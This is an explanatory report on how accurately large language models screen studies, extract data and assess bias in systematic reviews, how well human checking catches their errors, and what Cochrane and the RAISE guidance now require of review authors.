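*Value in Health* published the conference abstract in a supplement, but the full study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal by early December 2026.

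The June 2025 abstract concludes that LLMs can conduct and update reviews autonomously. The most important change in the revised version is that two people checked otto-SR's screening and extraction before the team ran the meta-analyses. The changes in significance are therefore evidence of what AI and people can do together, not of what would have happened without the checks.

The number of extra studies has also changed slightly, from 54 on a project page for the June 2025 preprint to the 50 implied by the later totals. The median was two per review, so at least three quarters of the extra studies must have come from six of the 12 reviews. Either a few of the original teams missed many studies, or otto-SR and those teams applied the eligibility criteria differently. The second explanation would be less favorable to otto-SR, although in the revised version two people reviewed every discrepancy.

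For risk of bias, the revised version covers 345 studies and reports agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, of 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, which covers non-randomised studies, and 0.74 for QUADAS-2. The abstract doesn't name the model that made these ratings. AC2 corrects for chance agreement but gives higher values than kappa when one rating is very common. For the program in the earlier example that rated every trial as low risk, kappa is 0 but Gwet's measure is about 0.76. A score of 0.98 is still very high, but it would be more convincing alongside the number of high-risk trials that otto-SR recognised. The team didn't compare otto-SR with people on this task, so the result doesn't show that it judges bias better than they do.

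### Objections and replies

Justin Clark of Bond University, who led the 2025 review of error rates, was initially excited by otto-SR and then disappointed. He told *Nature*, in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025), that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". The version of otto-SR he had read about didn't design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results.

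The revised preprint partly answers this by adding risk-of-bias assessment, and it now claims to automate only three of the most laborious tasks. Cao told *Nature* that otto-SR had updated one review in 20 minutes. The system's limits matter least in updates, because the protocol, search strategy and analysis plan already exist. Clark expected AI to be adding studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought it would be longer before AI could produce a review from scratch. Agent systems such as PARIS and AutoSynthesis have since attempted that, with mixed results.

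Outsiders have had little chance to test the system. In July 2025, a librarian writing in UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* couldn't assess it without access, though the developers offered to share a beta version. The system had still not been publicly released in 2026.

The developers also tested their own system, which is normal for a new tool but gives them many chances to make choices that favour it. Cao seems well aware of the wider problem. Cao and David Moher, another otto-SR contributor, co-authored the survey by Lai and colleagues, which found that researchers often report good performance from LLMs but rarely provide safeguards that readers can verify. According to Retraction Watch's *Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it for conflicts*, the journal invited the makers of AutoLit, an AI review tool, to write about it, published their paper, and retracted it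 a few months later over conflicts of interest, even though they had declared their equity in the company. The retraction doesn't show that the paper's results were wrong.

The human reviewers that otto-SR outperformed may have been unusually strict about which records they kept. Elicit, which sells a competing tool, reports a sensitivity of 98% for paired human reviewers screening abstracts, compared with 81.7% in the otto-SR study. Elicit's reviewers had a specificity of only 69%, so they would keep about 3,100 irrelevant records in the 10,000-record example. An AI that clearly beats one pair of reviewers on sensitivity might therefore lose to another pair with different instructions, though it would still save the second pair a lot of reading.

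Extraction scores vary just as much. The open-source system described earlier, from *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, was 75.3% accurate overall with o3, while otto-SR was 93.1% accurate with the smaller o3-mini. The o3 test was very small, and differences in the papers chosen and the scoring rules probably explain much of the gap.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief makes a more practical objection in *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a 2026 opinion piece in Nature. Cochrane has been trying out tools for screening and extraction, and so far the whole process has taken longer per review than working by hand, because both the tool and its operator need long training. The article doesn't name the tools or their models, so it isn't evidence about otto-SR, but it shows why a two-day run by a system's own developers is a poor guide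 to how long an ordinary team would need.

### Two other favourable evaluations

The time estimates from the London consultancy come from a two-year programme that compared AI with completed human reviews. All five authors work for the firm, Bridge Medical Consulting. Its main results, from *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, are:

| Task | Model and year of test | Amount tested | Result |
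|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract screening | GPT-4 and smaller specialised models, 2023 | 20,594 records | Sensitivity 89% to 98%, specificity 68% to 89% |
| Full-text screening | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 2,066 papers | Sensitivity at least 99%, specificity 6% to 22% |
| Data extraction | o3-mini, 2025 | 51,352 data points | Completeness 85% to 98%, accuracy 98% to 100% |
| Describing tables in words | o1-preview, 2024 | 9 passages | 8 rated good or medium |

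The sensitivity for titles and abstracts counts only studies that ended up in the final review, which the team calls "practical" sensitivity. The full-text result is weaker than it looks, because the team set GPT-4 Turbo to favour sensitivity and it kept between 78% and 94% of the papers it should have rejected. Keeping every paper would have given a sensitivity of 100%, so GPT-4 Turbo did only slightly better than no screening at all.

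The extraction result is much stronger. Median completeness was 92% and median accuracy was 100%, so o3-mini left some values out, which is the safer kind of error, but rarely entered a wrong one. However, completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. If an AI tends to leave out non-significant results, the treatment will look more effective than it is, even if every value in the table is correct.

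Kharawala and colleagues define accuracy in extraction as the proportion of matches with the human data, so the AI could equal the human reviewers but never outperform them. They conclude that AI is a very strong aid to experts but not yet an independent agent. A consultancy that carries out reviews benefits from both parts of that conclusion, since AI lowers its costs while clients still need its experts. The finding should therefore be confirmed by other groups, though the study's more than 50,000 data points still count as evidence.

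*Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* claims that its AI-assisted approach matched or exceeded human performance in tests on more than 30,000 data points. Screening sensitivity was 97.2%, specificity 96.84% and extraction accuracy 96.96%, and some tasks took up to 99% less time. These scores are close to otto-SR's. But the abstract gives no human scores for comparison, doesn't name the models or test dates, and doesn't disclose who developed the system or what interest they have in it. "AI-assisted" may also mean that people corrected some of the output. For now, the paper adds little to the case for letting AI work alone.

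### When the answer key contains mistakes

All these scores depend on the reference standard, and any human mistakes in it count against the AI. Suppose a review has 100 data items and its authors got 85 of them right, in line with the 15% estimate. An AI gets 95 right, and its five errors fall on items that the authors got right. The AI then agrees with the authors on only 80 items:

100 − 15 human errors − 5 AI errors = 80

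If a human answer key is wrong on 15% of items and an AI is wrong on a different 5%, the AI's published accuracy would be 80%, even though it made a third as many errors as the humans. A perfect AI would score only 85%. Similarly, in screening, an AI that keeps a relevant study the human reviewers overlooked is charged with a false positive. Otto-SR's screening test used the original reviews' decisions as its answer key, so some of Otto-SR's apparent errors may have been correct decisions.

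Researchers can fix mistakes in the key by having experts adjudicate the disagreements. But if the experts see the AI's answers first, the new key can favour the AI. Suppose an AI and a human extractor each get 90 of 100 items right and make their mistakes on different items. They disagree on 20 items, and a perfect adjudicator would side with each of them ten times. But the AI supplies a fluent reason and a quotation with every answer, and the adjudicator accepts half of its ten wrong answers:

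| | Items both agreed on | Disagreements won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 15 | 95% |
| Person | 80 | 5 | 85% |

The AI now appears ten percentage points more accurate than the human, even though the two are equally accurate. Adjudicating only the disagreements also leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected.

For extraction and risk of bias, the otto-SR team used blinded adjudication, which should reduce this problem if the adjudicators couldn't tell which answers came from the AI. Blinding is less effective when one side's answers have a recognisable style. The count of eligible studies is also limited, because it can include only studies that otto-SR or the original Cochrane reviewers found. Any study that both missed doesn't count against either, so the reviewers' score of 64 out of 114 (56%) may overstate the share of eligible studies they found.

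A fairer method is to have experts build the answer key from the papers before anyone sees the AI's answers, then score the AI and a separate group of reviewers against it. This is expensive, which is probably why tests of newer models can be very small. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) fixed its answer key in advance but tested extraction on only eight studies, with 48 fields each.

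### What a higher average would settle

If independent tests confirmed results like otto-SR's, it would be hard to justify having two people make every decision. A team could then reasonably give one reviewer's job to the AI and use the time saved on the search and difficult judgements. It would also be wrong to assume an answer is correct just because a person gave it. The models behind otto-SR are more than a year and a half old, so current systems may well do better.

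Human checking can still help when AI is more accurate on average, because a weaker reviewer can catch a stronger one's mistakes. In otto-SR's figures, the AI misses 3.3% of the relevant studies and the human reviewers miss 18.3%. If their errors were unrelated and the team kept every record that either kept, it would miss 0.6% (0.033 × 0.183). It is therefore more useful to compare AI alone with AI plus a human reviewer. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* comes closer to this comparison by testing AI extraction with human verification.

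An average can also hide failures on the data that matter most. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a 2025 test by Jansen and colleagues in which eight LLMs extracted hundreds of thousands of data points in less than an hour combined, a task that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. But accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. If an AI were 99% accurate on 18 of the 20 fields in an extraction form but only 60% accurate on the effect size and its standard error, its average would be 95%, higher than otto-SR's. Nobody should put its numbers into a meta-analysis without checking those two fields, though the team could probably leave most of the other 18 unchecked.

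Errors also spread differently when many teams use the same AI. Two human teams that misread a criterion will often misread it in different ways, so a later review may correct an earlier one. If hundreds of teams use one model that mistakes patient registries for non-human studies, as GPT-5.5 did in one test, all their reviews may leave out the same evidence. Cochrane's editor-in-chief raises a related worry that outsiders cannot examine whether a commercial tool disproportionately includes trials that favour one drug maker. A tool could do this and still have excellent average accuracy.

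A tool that performs well on average across five or seven reviews may still perform poorly on the next one. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that teams need to validate a tool in each review before using it there, because "we don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out". Tahmasebi and colleagues are part of a Cochrane project that aims to supply some of that evidence. Until it does, a team could check the AI closely on an early batch of records and papers, then do less checking of the fields and decisions where it makes few serious errors.

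## Does expert checking catch the errors?

Expert checking catches some errors but misses many. In the best study so far, which used AI models from 2023 and 2024, 9% of the data items extracted by AI were still wrong after people had checked them. People working without AI made slightly more errors and took longer. Checkers are most likely to miss an error when the AI has left something out or when they have come to trust the AI.

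### Why involve an expert?

Catching errors is the most obvious reason for expert oversight, but this reason weakens as models improve, because checkers also add errors by changing correct values. Suppose an AI gets 930 of 1,000 data items right, and a checker corrects 60% of the wrong items but introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. The checker fixes 42 errors and adds 9, which leaves 37 errors instead of 70. If a better model gets 995 items right, the same checker fixes 3 errors and adds 10, which leaves 12 errors instead of 5. These rates are illustrative, but for any checker who sometimes changes correct values, there is a level of AI accuracy above which checking every item adds more errors than it fixes.

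Experts can also judge context that isn't in the papers. Kitchenham and colleagues give the example of a group of well-run laboratory experiments that all used students or simple tasks. Someone who knows the field will doubt that the findings apply to professionals working on large projects.

Policy research depends heavily on this kind of judgement. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in a programme that writes rapid evidence reviews for the UK's foreign ministry. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used three AI tools on 19 reports, most of which were allotted six working days. They judged the tools ideal for four of the 19 questions, superficial for 11 and useless for three. The tools helped most when a researcher was getting to know a topic, and worked poorly on complex questions. One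 tool favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in richer countries. A specialist in the region would be more likely than a general reader to notice what was missing.

The pilot recorded researchers' opinions and did not measure accuracy. The programme also banned them from uploading documents, which must have limited what the tools could do. A current model with the right documents and a full briefing would probably do better. But someone would still have to tell it what a minister plans to do with the answer, so this reason for oversight would partly remain.

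Someone also has to be responsible for defending the review, correcting it and, if necessary, withdrawing it, even as models improve. The bodies that set review standards have their own rules about this. The responsible reviewer doesn't have to check every number, just as someone who signs off a meta-analysis doesn't redo the statistical software's arithmetic by hand. The reviewer does need good evidence that the process works and enough knowledge to notice when it has gone wrong.

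Kitchenham and colleagues argue that people would still have to supervise even a tool that could deliver a complete, documented review. They point out that expert opinion has misled science before, and that an AI's conclusions are not inherently more reliable than an expert's. This is a good argument for validating the process, but it doesn't show that a person must check every step of every review, especially if independent tests found that the tool made fewer mistakes than people.

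The remaining reason is to preserve the skill needed to judge AI output. Kitchenham and colleagues worry that researchers who hand over parts of a review may lose the ability to assess the results. They think people who have never done a review by hand are unlikely to know how to prompt a tool well or evaluate its output. PhD students also do reviews partly to learn their subject. Macnamara adds that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they work without it.

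This reason could become stronger as models improve, because teams will delegate more and see fewer mistakes to learn from. But Kitchenham and colleagues only argue the point and don't measure how quickly reviewers lose these skills. A team can reduce the risk with little extra effort by having trainees screen and extract part of each review before they see the AI's answers. The team can also use the trainees' work to test the AI.

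### What remained wrong after verification

The strongest evidence on checking comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025). It is a study within a review, an experiment on review methods carried out inside an ongoing review. It used six reviews of treatments and other interventions, which together supplied 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

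For each study, one process used Claude to extract the data and a person to verify it, while a separate process used only people. The Claude versions were 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded. Adjudicators who didn't know which process had produced which answers then judged the results:

| | Claude plus human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
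| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The process with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It was at least as good as the ordinary process, but 9.0% of items were still wrong after verification. That is about 840 items, or 13 per study, and about 230 of these errors were major.

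The reported 95% confidence intervals for accuracy (90.4% to 91.6% with Claude, 88.3% to 89.6% without) are probably too narrow, which makes the difference in accuracy less certain. They match a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent, but errors tend to cluster because one confusing paper or one tired extractor can produce many of them. The intervals for major errors overlap even as reported. Gartlehner and colleagues also acknowledge that classifying errors required subjective judgement and that they had trouble tracking time consistently.

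The team's conclusion became more cautious before publication. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concludes that using an LLM can improve accuracy and save time. The journal version says that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative" to human-only methods, which better fits a difference of two percentage points.

The study compared two complete processes, so the difference between their results doesn't show how many of Claude's mistakes the verifiers caught. The 91% could have come from a good draft checked carelessly or a poor draft checked carefully. A much better model would probably make fewer errors in the first draft, but the verifiers might also read it less carefully.

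*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, posted in June, for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. The team will also test whether Claude can find and correct its own errors. The adjudicator will examine only the items on which the semi-automated and human-only processes disagree, so any mistake that both make will count as correct.

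### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this bias in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, supposedly with help from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

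| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which shows that expertise alone is not enough protection. The experiment doesn't give an error rate for systematic reviews, where the checker can usually compare an answer with the text of a paper.

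People checking a review might be biased in less obvious ways. Macnamara suggests that even if an AI only highlights relevant passages, reviewers may give them more weight than the rest of the paper. Detailed explanations can make this worse by increasing trust in a wrong answer. Others reject a tool's answers even when it outperforms them, which can lead them to replace correct data with errors.

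Seeing AI output can also improve people's work. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a test in which two people picked the ten most relevant records from sets of 100. When an AI system called TrialMind had ranked the records first, their recall was 71.4% higher in relative terms and they took 44.2% less time. With only two participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It also depended on the ranking being good, since a poor one could just as easily have misled them.

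Some review tools try to guarantee oversight by making users approve each stage. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, CoSLR, which uses GPT-4o to draft research questions, search queries and reports. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report. In October and November 2025, 63 people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes each, then answered a survey.

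Of the 63 participants, 22 (35%) rated their trust in the summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 rated it at 1 or 2. Those who trusted the unchecked output more tended to expect larger time savings. But nearly 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually.

The survey measured attitudes after a very short trial, and nobody observed whether the participants checked anything. Some may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the approvals that CoSLR already required. Islam and colleagues didn't measure the reports' accuracy either, so a high rating wasn't necessarily a mistake. Their criticism of the approval steps is still convincing, because a user can satisfy each step with a single confirmation, which shows that the step took place but not that anyone read the output.

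### Why omissions are harder to notice

Expert checkers can find wrong entries more easily than omissions. If an AI enters 31 falls for the exercise group and the paper reports 13, the checker can find the mistake by looking at one table. But if the AI leaves the field for fractures blank, the checker has to search the whole paper to find out whether the trial didn't report fractures or the AI overlooked them. In screening, a wrongly excluded study is even harder to notice, because it is one of thousands of records that nobody plans to open.

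Omissions also seem to be common. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, missed items were the most frequent error in both processes. The process that used Claude had 99.2% precision but only 89.4% sensitivity, so the values it recorded were nearly always right, but it missed about a tenth of what it should have found. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found the same pattern in Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini, which extracted data precisely but left out key information. Customised prompts raised their recall by up to 15%. By contrast, the o3-based extractor described earlier entered wrong values more often than it left gaps.

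When omissions are the main problem, it would be better for a checker to start with the blank fields, because the filled ones are the most reliable part of the output. The missing result may also be outside the main paper. Macnamara points out that careful reviewers look at supplements, registrations and earlier versions of a study, while the output of an LLM that receives only the PDF can seem to cover everything.

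### Ways to divide the work

| Design | What people do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reviewer | One person works separately from the AI, and another settles the disagreements | Reveals items that only one of them missed | Doesn't reveal mistakes they share |
| Check everything | Compare every AI answer with the source | Covers every answer | Takes the most checking and is open to automation bias |
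| Check a sample | Check randomly chosen answers | Estimates the error rate cheaply | Leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected |
| Check uncertain cases | Check answers that have low confidence or change between runs | Concentrates effort on likely errors | Misses confident mistakes |

Using AI as a second reviewer works best for catching omissions. If a person and an AI each miss 10% of the items and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of items will be missed by both. For another 18%, one will have a value and the other a blank, so the person settling disagreements knows where to look.

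*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, tested Elicit and ChatGPT and recommends using AI as a second reviewer alongside a human extractor. Both tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1. The researchers found seven invented values, about 4% of the extracted data. An invented value will usually differ from the human extractor's entry, so it should show up as a disagreement.

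Expert checking works only if the expert finishes the task before seeing the AI's answers. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a 2026 review, two people extracted the data independently and only then compared it with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This protects against automation bias but saves no labour. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend the same order for assessing risk of bias and synthesising qualitative findings, with AI used only to check people's work.

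Replacing one of two human screeners with an AI can also cause a review to miss many more relevant studies. In *HUMAN, AI, OR BOTH?*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Younan, Gao and colleagues compared three ways of screening 4,252 records. Sensitivity was 64.8% with two people, 39.4% with AI alone and 14.3% with a person and an AI together. Before adjudication, the combination could not have missed more studies than the AI alone if the AI had made the same decisions in both tests and the team had kept every record that either the person or the AI kept. The poor result must therefore reflect a different AI setup, a stricter rule for keeping records, or the human adjudication that followed. The abstract doesn't name the model or explain how the team combined the decisions, so it is mainly a warning to test the whole process and not just the AI.

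Checking only uncertain cases can save effort. In *AUTOMATED QUALITY ASSURANCE FOR LLM-ASSISTED EVIDENCE EXTRACTION IN SYSTEMATIC REVIEWS*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues tested a system that accepts values when the model's confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a person. Of 272 values, it accepted 116 without a check, and 95.7% of those were right. By the developers' estimate, this took 33.2% less effort than checking every field, and the final data were 98.2% accurate.

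The estimate assumes that people correct every error they are shown. The published figures imply that 33 of the 272 values were wrong, including five of the accepted ones. If people caught only 60% of the errors they saw, about 13 errors would remain after checking every value and about 16 after checking only the uncertain ones. Imperfect checking therefore leaves more errors under both methods but narrows the gap between them. The developers, who work at the review software company Evidence Prime, tested their own system by replaying old extraction tasks, so they calculated the effort they report rather than timing it.

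A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether its screening decisions are correct, as the calibration tests showed. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of repeated screening runs, recommends checking a sample of decisions even when every run agreed, to catch mistakes that a model makes every time. Teams can also vary the amount of checking by type of data, verifying every effect size and standard error but only a sample of fields such as publication year.

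### What a sample of rejected records can show

In the earlier example, the AI screener rejected about 8,900 of 10,000 records. If a person read a random 300 of the rejected records and found no relevant study, the sample would still be too small to rule out a serious loss of relevant studies.

If a share p of the rejected records is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

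(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

When a sample contains no relevant studies, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. One per cent of 8,900 is 89, so the screener could have missed up to 89 relevant studies. It kept 95, so its sensitivity could be as low as 52%.

The upper limit is not an estimate of how many studies the screener missed. In the example, the screener missed five, and a sample of 300 rejected records would contain none of them about 84% of the time. If the screener had missed 20, the sample would contain none about half the time. To rule out ten or more missed studies with 95% confidence, someone would have to read about 2,300 of the rejected records and find nothing relevant. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every relevant study.

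Small samples are much better at detecting large failures. For example, when GPT-5.5 misclassified patient registries as non-human studies, a random sample of 50 of its rejections would have contained about four relevant references, enough to alert the team.

Teams can improve a sample by reading more of the doubtful records. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) sampled 150 of the 2,343 records that an LLM had rejected twice. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant, which gave an upper limit of about 4% on the share of relevant papers in that group, and the team accepted the rest of the group unread. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejections needed a closer look. None turned out to be relevant, but the team decided to review all the remaining records in that group. The 4% limit still allows up to 40 missed papers per 1,000 rejections, so accepting the high-confidence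 group unread was riskier than it may have seemed.

Finding relevant studies in a sample of excluded records doesn't show which of the unchecked records are also relevant. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader reread 122 of 591 excluded records, including some for each of the 41 reasons for exclusion, and found seven eligible papers. The team restored those seven and estimated that about 21 more remained among the 469 unchecked records. That loss was small for a review of 1,522 papers, but the same finding in a review of 20 trials would be a good reason to reread everything.

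### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

One objection to full checking is that it takes as long as doing the work without AI. That was true of full-text screening in the London consultancy's records. Kitchenham and colleagues also cite trials in which verifying an AI's synthesis of qualitative findings took as much effort as doing the synthesis by hand, because the checker had to go back to all the studies.

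Data extraction is different, because finding a number usually takes longer than confirming it. Gartlehner and colleagues found a saving of 41 minutes, and *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes faster than human extraction. ChatGPT's part took 26.6 seconds, so a faster model would barely shorten the total. Tools that make checking quicker should help more. *EviStreams* (2026), for example, presents an open-source platform that shows each extracted value beside the quotation it came from.

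Other results are less impressive. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial on papers about emerging infections, LLM assistance cut the time per task by 7.9 minutes, or about 23%. The confidence interval ran from 17.3 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower, so the assistance may not have saved any time. Every answer was correct in both groups, but there were only 20 answers in total. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* reports that people took 755 seconds to assess a trial's risk of bias with an older tool, RobotReviewer, and 824 seconds without it.

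In *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues found 56 studies that reported savings in time or workload, but 45 were about title-and-abstract screening and only two about extraction. The median time saving of 60% comes from just eight data points. The objection is therefore strong for synthesis and some full-text screening but weak for extraction, where full checking still seems to leave a useful saving.

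### Does a named reviewer only take the blame?

A more serious objection is that a person who approves AI output without reading it only provides someone to blame if it is wrong. CoSLR's approval steps make this easy. Telling reviewers they are responsible may not solve the problem. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions.

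Islam and colleagues suggest matching the effort of a check to the damage an error could do. Before approving a synthesis, for example, the user might have to open a cited source or confirm certain claims against the evidence. They cite earlier experiments in which measures that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI, although users liked those measures less. High satisfaction ratings for a tool are therefore poor evidence that people check its output properly.

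A team can also test its checkers by planting a few known errors, including omissions, in the AI's output, counting how many the checkers find, and then correcting any they missed. Keeping a log of corrections helps too, although a checker who changes nothing may have received accurate output.

Naming a responsible person is still useful, because readers who find a mistake need someone who can investigate and correct it. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they have access to the papers, enough time to read them and the authority to reject the AI's answers. A reviewer given an hour to approve 500 screening decisions has about seven seconds for each, and whoever set that schedule shares responsibility for the errors the reviewer misses.

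## What do the bodies that set review standards now require?

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews let authors use AI if they show that it won't make the review less rigorous, report how they used it and take responsibility for the result. The organisations specify what to disclose but haven't set a minimum accuracy for tools. Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether authors comply.

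### What the joint statement permits and demands

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*, set out the rules for authors who publish with any of four organisations: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a health research body at the University of Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. All four published the statement in their own journals in November 2025. Authors have four main duties:

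- **Responsibility.** They answer for the review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI.
- **Rigour.** They must show that the tool is sound, that it suits this particular review and that it doesn't make the conclusions less trustworthy.
- **Reporting.** They must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements".
- **Law and ethics.** They must respect copyright, licences, confidentiality and data protection, and avoid plagiarism.

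The organisations also expect human oversight, but the statement doesn't specify who should check what.

The statement allows review authors to use AI at any stage of the review and to prepare the manuscript, and it doesn't ban any task. They can justify a tool by citing published evaluations or a similar review whose authors properly justified using it. If they are unsure about the tool, they may need to pilot it in their own review. They generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling, grammar or structure, though individual journals may have stricter rules.

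Authors must declare any use of AI in eligibility decisions, data extraction, risk-of-bias ratings, synthesis and GRADE ratings, and in drafting plain-language summaries or any text about the strength of the evidence. For each use, they should report the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it is good enough, its limitations and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. The definition of AI includes older machine learning, so a team using ASReview has the same duties as one using an LLM.

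Flemyng and colleagues also call on developers to publish how their tools work, what data they used for testing and where the tools perform badly. The four organisations can't compel companies to do this, but their review authors can choose a different tool if a company doesn't.

### RAISE and its three papers

The statement supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). The first paper, RAISE 1, gives recommendations for review authors, methodologists, organisations that produce reviews, and developers. RAISE 2 covers building and evaluating AI tools, and RAISE 3 covers choosing and using them.

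According to Thomas and Hair, RAISE began with a survey that drew 164 responses. The first version, a single paper, appeared in September 2024, and a three-paper version followed in summer 2025. By April 2026 the team had updated the three-paper version twice and submitted it to Research Synthesis Methods. The joint statement tells authors to always use the latest version of RAISE, so their obligations can change without a new statement.

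The bodies that set review standards have already become stricter about LLMs. The 2025 statement left piloting to review authors' judgement. RAISE 3 now gives every LLM-based tool the same recommendation, "proceed with mitigations", as Flemyng (2026) explains in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*. A team using such a tool must either have people verify its output or validate the tool within the review.

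Before that, the team works through RAISE 3's responsible handover framework, which covers the tool's purpose, training and test data, measured performance, ease of use, licences and documentation. The team then decides to proceed, to proceed with mitigations or not to proceed. Reasons not to proceed include no published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that come only from the developer, no way to audit the output, and terms that let the company train models on uploaded material without an opt-out. A team that took the reason about developer-only claims seriously would have had to wait for an independent test of otto-SR, despite its impressive scores.

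### The five categories of use

RAISE 3 sorts uses of AI into five categories, each with its own disclosure. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, a slide presentation by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, two of RAISE's authors, places several tasks in these categories. The placements below for searching and synthesis come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, Nested Knowledge's guide to the April 2026 edition. Nested Knowledge, the company behind AutoLit, describes the guide as incomplete and based on its own interpretation, so teams should check those rows against RAISE 3.

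| Category | Tasks | What to disclose | Source of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Meta-analysis by rule-based software | The use, with a brief justification | Nested Knowledge |
| Human verification | Framing the question, translating search queries, drafting text | How people checked the output, and why the use is justified | Flemyng and Lenkewitz |
| Validation within the review | Screening, data extraction, quality assessment (including risk of bias) | How the team tested the tool in this review, and why the use is justified | Flemyng and Lenkewitz |
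| Exploratory and supplementary | Searching for studies | The same as for validation within the review | Nested Knowledge |
| Not acceptable | Using an LLM to combine results across studies | Not applicable | Nested Knowledge |

A review team verifies an AI's output by checking whether the answers are correct, and validates an AI tool by testing whether the tool performs well enough on that particular review. If it does, the team can use later answers without checking every one. A team that has an LLM translate a search query for another database should therefore read the whole query, but a team that has validated an LLM for data extraction could check only some of its entries.

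Searching is in a weak category because some AI search tools find fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search finds, which is consistent with the results for Elicit. The ban on synthesis covers using an LLM to read several studies and state their combined result. An LLM may still write the code for a meta-analysis if someone on the team can review it. A system like AutoForest, which uses standard software to pool the results, would probably be acceptable for that step, but its extraction would still need validation.

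Nested Knowledge's guide doesn't exactly match the presentation. The guide puts general text generation under exploratory use, whereas Flemyng and Lenkewitz put text drafting under human verification. The company also sells tools for most of these tasks and describes the tools as validated. Its validation studies may help a team choose a tool, but they can't replace a test within the team's own review.

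None of these categories fits an agent that carries out a whole review. Thomas and Hair recommend evaluating each stage of a multi-stage tool separately. This is sensible but not sufficient, because an error at one stage can damage the input to the next.

### Using an LLM as the second screener

Suppose the team reviewing exercise classes and falls has one person to screen 10,000 titles and abstracts and wants an LLM as the second screener. Flemyng and colleagues favour something similar for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to save time. They cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

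If 100 of the records are relevant, the person would miss about 13. An LLM with 90% sensitivity would find nearly 12 of those if its errors were unrelated to the person's, but it might find only six or seven if the studies that people miss are also hard for LLMs. Either way, the review finds more relevant records, as long as the team keeps every record that either screener keeps and doesn't discard relevant ones when it settles disagreements.

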